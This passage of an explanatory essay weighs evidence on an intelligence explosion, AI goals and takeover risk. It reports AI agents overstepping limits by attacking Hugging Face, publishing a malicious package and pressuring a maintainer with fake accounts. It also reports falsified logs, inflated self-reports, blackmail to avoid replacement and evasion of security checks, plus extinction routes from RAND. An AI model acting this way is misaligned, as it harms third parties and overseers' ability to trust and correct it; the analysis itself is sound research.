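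This is a strong argument against sudden change in hospitals, courts and most businesses. It is weaker for AI companies, which can give a new model to their own researchers before the public has heard of it. If an intelligence explosion depends only on what happens inside a few laboratories, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. Slow adoption might still limit how much power the resulting systems could acquire, which is a separate matter from how capable they are.

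*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls the intelligence explosion an elegant possibility that nobody has observed in sixty years. It argues that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains and then stalled, and that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. Annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

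The sixty years are weak evidence, because Good's claim concerns what happens once machines design machines better than people do, and for nearly all of that period no machine came close. The two charts in the paper are weak evidence as well. MMLU scores cannot go above 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach it. El Louadi calculated the smooth line in the other chart from the growth of computing power, using a formula in which performance depends on computing power. The line would therefore show no sudden acceleration even if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

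The historical claim, that AI had not sustained its own improvement by November 2025, is better supported. The evidence since then covers what AI can do at its best, whether it can do AI research, and whether AI research has sped up.

### Mathematics and office work

One might expect a system that learns from human writing to level off near the best human work. Mathematics is a good place to check, because experts can verify an answer that none of them could find. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the answers that the researchers could clearly assess, 6.5% were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. In the following year AI helped to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 87 years, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of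 RSI?*

Such results show that AI can outperform the best people in some demanding intellectual fields.

A system that works on a proof can make thousands of attempts and discard those that fail a check, but most jobs don't provide such clear feedback to learn from. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that led its own index of AI capabilities. AI that falls short of ordinary employees at such work is not yet a superintelligence, even if it is very good at mathematics.

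### Can AI invent better AI?

AI research is the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI published in October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had access to the internet.

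On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but the figure fell to 15% after correcting for work outside the rules and for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Both noted in their internal records that this would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up did not mention it and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing.

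The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on an unacknowledged partial copy of the human technique. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both obstacles.

The result shows that the models could not reliably produce a good new idea and test it honestly without supervision. It doesn't mean that they do 15% as well as a typical researcher, because the test involved a single successful human technique, which many human projects would also fail to match.

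A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter named after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, describes two case studies. Agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing time. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors, who judged the results, rejected both pieces of research.

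Agents do better when the goal is a number they can check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI systems helped with four recent improvements, but people contributed the deeper ones, such as a new optimisation method that cut training time by 21%. On another task, an AI-written program ran more than 15% faster than the best human-written programs. The experts who set that task thought the AI's strategy was similar to that of the best people but better executed.

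OpenAI reported similarly uneven results for its own agents, which succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. AI currently seems to work like a very fast research assistant with poor judgement. Such an assistant could still speed up research a great deal, which would partly meet the model's condition that AI supplies the labour.

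### Is AI research already speeding up?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) lists the main figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's corrections. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the company did not consider the difference statistically significant. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the report attributed to greater investment and computing power.

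At the end of November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to faster development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). His claim conflicts less with the October report than it appears to, because he used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps people develop later models, whereas others reserve it for AI that designs its successor alone. Google had also released more models since the report. But the interview is weak evidence of an acceleration, because it gave no new figures, whereas the report contains measurements. An executive whose company is competing for customers also has reason to describe its progress favourably.

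The strongest evidence for one comes from Anthropic, where METR's researchers examined internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

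METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Its researchers ruled out faster growth in computing power as an explanation. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Also, when one person works faster, the whole company may not speed up, because the delay may move to another stage.

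METR lists reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Some of the increase shows up only in models that Anthropic has not released. Above all, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access and for free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

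The findings at the two companies may be compatible. Google DeepMind's 30% is near the bottom of METR's range, and an acceleration of that size could easily go undetected in a few months of data. AI seems to be speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, probably by a substantial amount.

That is not yet an explosion, because research labour jumps and progress speeds up whenever AI takes over work that people used to do, whether φ + λ is above or below 1. After that, the pace would keep rising as AI improved if the sum is above 1, even if the supply of chips and money stopped growing faster, but would fall back if the sum is below 1. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, but said that it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not confident.

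### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate changed several prominent forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027" about AI taking over AI research, had already revised its dates during the year. In April its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the middle of his forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group's forecasts barely changed.

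Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

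These forecasts rest largely on METR's finding, so they don't independently confirm it. They also go well beyond it, because METR's finding concerns an assistant that roughly doubles the pace of research, while the forecasts concern a system that needs no human researchers. Epoch AI's test a month earlier suggests that AI still has to improve at original ideas, careful experiments and honest reporting. Progress could be quick, but measuring its speed doesn't show how much more is needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they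 be?* (2026).

If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, companies could run many copies of it. The number of human researchers would no longer limit progress, though the supply of chips and the time needed for experiments still would. For the forecast about virtually all tasks to come true, AI that is excellent at improving AI would also have to become better than people at work where success is hard to measure and practice is slow.

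## Would such systems pursue goals that conflict with ours?

A system that could outplan every human would still do no harm if its goals matched ours or if it had none. The argument that its goals might differ from ours begins with two philosophical claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. For years there was little evidence to test them against. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and investigators have since published long accounts of what the agents did and the reasons they gave.

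### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom named it in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", where the argument runs roughly like this:

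1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. That skill helps an agent achieve its ends but does not settle what they are.
3. An agent could therefore be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The second premise goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone never motivates anyone to act. Bostrom thinks the thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs, such as those about what is morally right, might motivate whoever holds them, but an agent could still have other desires strong enough to override them. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A mind too simple to form the idea of democracy can't aim at it, and an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

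The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and people often infer too much from it. It doesn't settle which minds companies will build. A company that trains a model on human writing and rewards it for being helpful is not choosing at random from all possible minds. But if the thesis is true, we can't count on a machine being good simply because it is intelligent.

### Why different goals might favour the same means

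The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't win games while off. Bostrom generalised this into the claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for many different goals. These include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. An agent has reason to keep its present goals because it can predict that it would do less to achieve them if it were retrained to pursue others.

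As an argument for conflict with people, it needs several premises:

1. The system has goals about how the world turns out and makes plans to achieve them.
2. For most such goals, continued operation and more resources raise the chance of success.
3. A capable planner notices this and acts on it when the benefit exceeds the cost.
4. People control most resources, and they can switch the system off or change its goals.
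5. Most goals would therefore give the system some reason to act against people.

The argument doesn't depend on malice, but a system's reason to acquire resources can be weak. A system that has to book a flight by this evening gains nothing from owning a power station, and a system that also cares about the law has strong reasons against trying to take one. The argument is strongest for goals that are ambitious, have no natural end and leave little room for other concerns.

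### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) put part of this argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a small example that illustrates the main idea, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, and the right path leads to a hub from which the agent can go on to one of three others, B, C or D. The agent knows the reward for each end state and cares about nothing else.

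Now draw the four rewards at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance that A has it is 1/4. In the other three cases out of four, the agent should go to the hub. One can also count. Four different rewards can sit on four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the largest is behind the hub. With *n* end states behind the hub,

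P(the hub is the better choice) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

Suppose an AI system has four options: being switched off, or one of three ways of carrying on. If the reward for each option is drawn at random, carrying on in some way will have the highest reward three-quarters of the time. With 99 ways of carrying on, that rises to 99%.

In the paper, an agent's "power" is roughly the best result it can still reach, averaged over many possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 for an agent committed to A and 3/4 for an agent at the hub. Turner and colleagues prove the tendency for a much wider class of environments. When one choice leaves open equivalents of all the options that another does, plus others, it is the better choice for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

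None of this shows that the systems companies train will seek power. Developers choose rewards rather than drawing them at random, and if they put the highest reward on A, the best policy is to go to A, however many states lie behind the hub. The theorem is also about optimal policies, which collect the most reward possible, and Turner and colleagues warn that training rarely finds these. In a later essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued that reward in training is a signal that alters a system's behaviour, and that the finished system need not pursue reward at all. A follow-up paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, but it still counts possible settings of a system without showing which of them training would produce.

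The count also depends on how the options are described. If B, C and D differ only in the colour of a wall, and no reward depends on that colour, the agent has only two options that matter and the hub no longer has an advantage.

### Thorstad and Gallow on what convergence leaves out

Thorstad argues that the plausible form of instrumental convergence is weaker than the form the argument needs. Resources would help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue them. And pursuing some resources is very different from taking so many that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad thinks the leading theorems do not establish the stronger form.

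In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and gaining resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

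A defender of Bostrom can reply that resources usually do bring more choices, since their owner can leave them unused. I think this reply works for unclaimed resources, but taking resources from people also removes options, such as working with those people later, and risks a fight.

 Whether seizing them pays therefore depends on how easily the system would win.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

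Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?" (2022) that the standard argument for existential risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". As they reconstruct it, the argument combines the premise that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control with the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They hold that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, the whole range of abilities by which people dominate other species, while the second requires *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to given ends. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having, so an agent with it might drop a pointless or monstrous goal. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that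 at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same.

The objection succeeds against anyone who moves from "smarter than us at everything" to "indifferent to reasons" without explanation. But there are two good replies. First, being able to reflect on a goal is different from being moved to change it. A con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it, because reflection has to start from something the agent already cares about. Second, the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", and Carlsmith's version relies on the three APS properties instead. Müller and Cannon would need to show that nothing could have those properties without also coming to care about the right things. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

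### Would a capable system want power, or understand us too well to harm us?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social primates, for whom status helped survival and reproduction. LeCun and Zador concluded that machines, which have no such history, would seek power only if somebody built the drive into them.

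This argument rules out the villainous AI of films, but not instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a built-in drive. Russell's standard reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so even an order for coffee gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun answered that only incompetent designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards and no way to correct it. The disagreement is then mostly an engineering one, about whether developers can specify the safeguards and whether training makes a system respect them.

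The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues against the idea of a superintelligence that takes instructions literally. Russell had imagined a machine that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and does so by getting rid of people. Mitchell finds it implausible that a machine could be intelligent enough to carry out such a plan but lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted it. Language models have shown that she was largely right about understanding. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually explain what a request meant and why an action would be wrong. The incidents of 2026 are useful evidence on the separate question of whether that understanding controls what they do.

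### How to tell a goal from a bad habit

The same harmful act can have different causes. An agent may be pursuing its assigned task with too little regard for anything else. It may be imitating something in its training text or responding to the artificial conditions of a test. Or it may have a stable goal of its own.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A reckless agent should cause harm that helps it complete its task. An agent that is only playing along with what it believes is an exercise should stop when it sees clear evidence that the victims are real. An agent with a stable goal should pursue it across unrelated tasks and continue after correction, and should sometimes put that goal ahead of its assigned task or hide it from people.

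A 2025 experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the explanations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models free access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. That counts against the idea that it was knowingly acting out a story. But the experiment is weak evidence of a lasting wish to survive, because the researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way to avoid replacement, and a model trained on fiction may have just continued the plot.

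### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what some of those agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

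OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The systems were only trying to pass a test. They had deduced the flags within hours, but had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any system that had not used the specified flaw. Their aim at Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the systems could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

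An AI classifier sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully.

This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks all came to seek access, information and computing resources because these might be useful. But several ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. One had a very large budget left but judged sacrifice rational because its own chance of passing was already close to zero. Omohundro's argument can accommodate this, since it gives an agent a reason to keep running only while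 that serves its goal.

The agents showed some of the common sense Mitchell describes, often noting that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part, another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it was social engineering. These scruples rarely changed much. One agent acknowledged the limits and still continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

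At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small trials. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling an imaginary scorer, although this kind of deception can look like an attempt to hide something from their makers. The agents also tried to get around automated security checks that blocked their next step, but they rarely reasoned about how to deceive people, and that reasoning was weak.

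Most of this evidence supports the explanation that the agents were recklessly pursuing their task. Their willingness to give up their own tasks for the group fits less well, since nobody had told them to do that. A researcher at OpenAI noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain this willingness. The agents may also have been imitating how people in a desperate team talk. By agreement, the investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse, so it cannot rule out a more lasting loyalty to other agents.

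The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand records, many of them millions of words long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any. They also could not question the research model that had carried out most of the attack.

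One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to finish a task and found that communication and concealment helped. The two views are compatible, because an agent that attacks a company just to pass a test is alarming whether or not it has any other goal.

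### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's incidents are easier to study because each involved a single agent. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

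The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. The model published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

Anthropic then reran the model from points in the original record, with changes. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in only 1% of its steps. In the reruns, evidence that the target was real strongly affected what the model said but barely changed what it did. In reruns from one point, such evidence raised the share in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, while the rate of harmful action stayed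 at about 45%.

That is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. It is also hard to explain as a settled wish to attack, because one unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route in every rerun. In 22% of the reruns, though, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. Once the model had started on a plan, it seems to have interpreted new evidence in whatever way let the plan continue.

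Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when answering in what the researchers called a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers the effect small, but the difference suggests that the model adjusts its account to its audience.

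Other Claude models in the incidents behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional one. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These cases also look like careless work on a task, and Opus 4.7's is perhaps the most ordinary example.

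The company was judging its own product and relied heavily on AI graders. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### What happened when testers said the victim was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately left internet access on and had some safety filters off. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of these, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt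 failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The institute's first report left unclear how far the model knew that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to try to find out. They either let the model continue from a summary of its work so far or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. When asked, it often answered that an attack would harm real people, but when left to continue from the same situation, it often attacked.

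The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also gave bad arguments that real people were simulated, but never that simulated people were real, a pattern AISI calls "motivated reasoning".

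This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that one clear sentence stopped the attack. The incidents were different, but the sentence's position may also matter. Anthropic put it in the latest output, which the model read just before acting, while AISI put it in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found that instructions lose their effect within three steps, so a fact in a summary could easily lose its effect too.

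AISI's reruns were simulations, but Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the model's justifications for treating the people in them as simulated were invalid on the evidence it had. They say evaluators should count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. They are right that this excuse isn't enough to dismiss the behaviour, particularly since the original incident involved a real person. But a rerun can't show how often the model would attack outside a test, and the model may have attacked partly because it was trained on exercises in which attacking is the correct answer. The study therefore supports recklessness as an explanation, with some contribution from test conditions, and gives no sign that the model had an aim beyond the exercise.

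The behaviour varies widely between models. In Anthropic's reruns from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though. Newer Claude models attack less often, but there is disagreement about whether this is because they are better trained or better at recognising a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did harm roughly 80% of the time. Newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

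### Looking for goals of the system's own

Testers have also looked more directly for stable goals. A model that had the goal of keeping its freedom of action would have a reason to sabotage research on controlling AI. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In later tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and more often misrepresented its reasoning in its outputs. The institute cannot rule out that models behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. A model with hidden goals would have reason to do this, so finding no sabotage is weaker evidence against such goals than it may seem.

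The evidence so far favours recklessness over goals of the systems' own. This is less worrying, because a reckless agent stops when its task ends, and nobody has shown one carrying an aim from one assignment to the next. However, Carlsmith's argument does not depend on systems having secret goals. If a company gives a reckless agent a year-long task with no clear limit, such as increasing the company's profits, the task itself gives the agent a lasting goal, and its habit of explaining away obstacles could bring it into conflict with people. We do not yet know whether training can remove that habit faster than companies lengthen the tasks.

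In October 2026, METR published an outside review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this is correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. The risk therefore needs to be reassessed for each stronger model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

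## Could a hostile AI kill or overpower everyone, and could people stop it?

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models could not do enough damage. How capable an AI would have to be depends on the outcome. Killing everyone on Earth would be extraordinarily difficult, and researchers at the RAND Corporation have studied whether AI could do it. Taking power from people permanently may be easier. People would presumably resist either attempt, and many sceptics expect them to have plenty of chances to prevent the catastrophe long before it began.

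### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, explains its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and set aside whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction, because people would survive it.

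The team examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the atmosphere, and judged nuclear weapons the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

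The team could not rule out pathogens as an extinction threat. Vermeer calls an engineered pandemic a plausible one, but some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would need another way to reach them. The researchers are more guarded in the report, writing that they could not determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

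The most surprising result was that manufactured greenhouse gases could cause human extinction. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the team's hypothesis. It adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute, and people could do the same thing without AI.

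Vermeer's team also identified four things an AI would need in order to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating once there are no people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, but he considers it plausible that someone will build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

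The findings are less reassuring than "very hard" suggests. The researchers considered each route mostly by itself, but they acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine several, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Nuclear weapons could therefore contribute to an extinction that they could not cause alone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would have no reason to keep to the three routes RAND studied. That is true, but the same objection would apply to a study of thirty routes, so it carries little weight unless somebody describes a more effective route.

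The first requirement on the list is more doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for an attacker that has to work in secret while governments can still stop it. But humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by taking their land or changing their environment for other reasons. An AI that already controlled most of industry might do the same to people, without needing to hide. RAND's study is about an attack from a position of weakness, so it has little bearing on that case.

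### The last survivors

According to the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could cause extinction only if it reached people in nearly every environment on Earth and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would also have to outpace people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

Human extinction is far more extreme than even a terrible catastrophe. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster that killed 99% of them would leave 82 million, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99995% of people to leave only 4,000 alive.

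Each further step is also harder than the one before. The people still alive are those the attack has so far failed to reach, often because they live in remote places or had time to prepare. And if enough people died, the RAND researchers write, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI without robots that could run the power stations would have to hunt for the last few thousand people after the stations had stopped.

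Permanently disempowering humanity would avoid much of this difficulty. It doesn't involve two of RAND's four requirements. The AI wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction, and it wouldn't need to be able to survive without people, because a conquered population could keep the power stations running. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The organisation argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

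The example shows that a threat can achieve what killing alone could not. But it omits that Dutch soldiers had already died in several days of fighting, and that the Dutch surrendered to an army that had invaded their country and could police it afterwards. An AI would need people or machines to do that. The occupation also ended after five years, because outside powers defeated Germany. Disempowerment would be existential only if no such power remained and no later revolt succeeded. Gaining control may therefore be much easier than killing everyone, but keeping it forever could be very hard. The Existential Risk Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it.

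### "Don't build one"

People would make a long series of decisions before a system that could overpower humanity existed. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that anyone can imagine a malevolent computer that is all-powerful and impossible to switch off, and that the way to deal with it is "straightforward: don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues, who quote both men, note that Schmidt was himself warning of existential risk by 2023, although he was thinking of malicious users rather than superintelligence.

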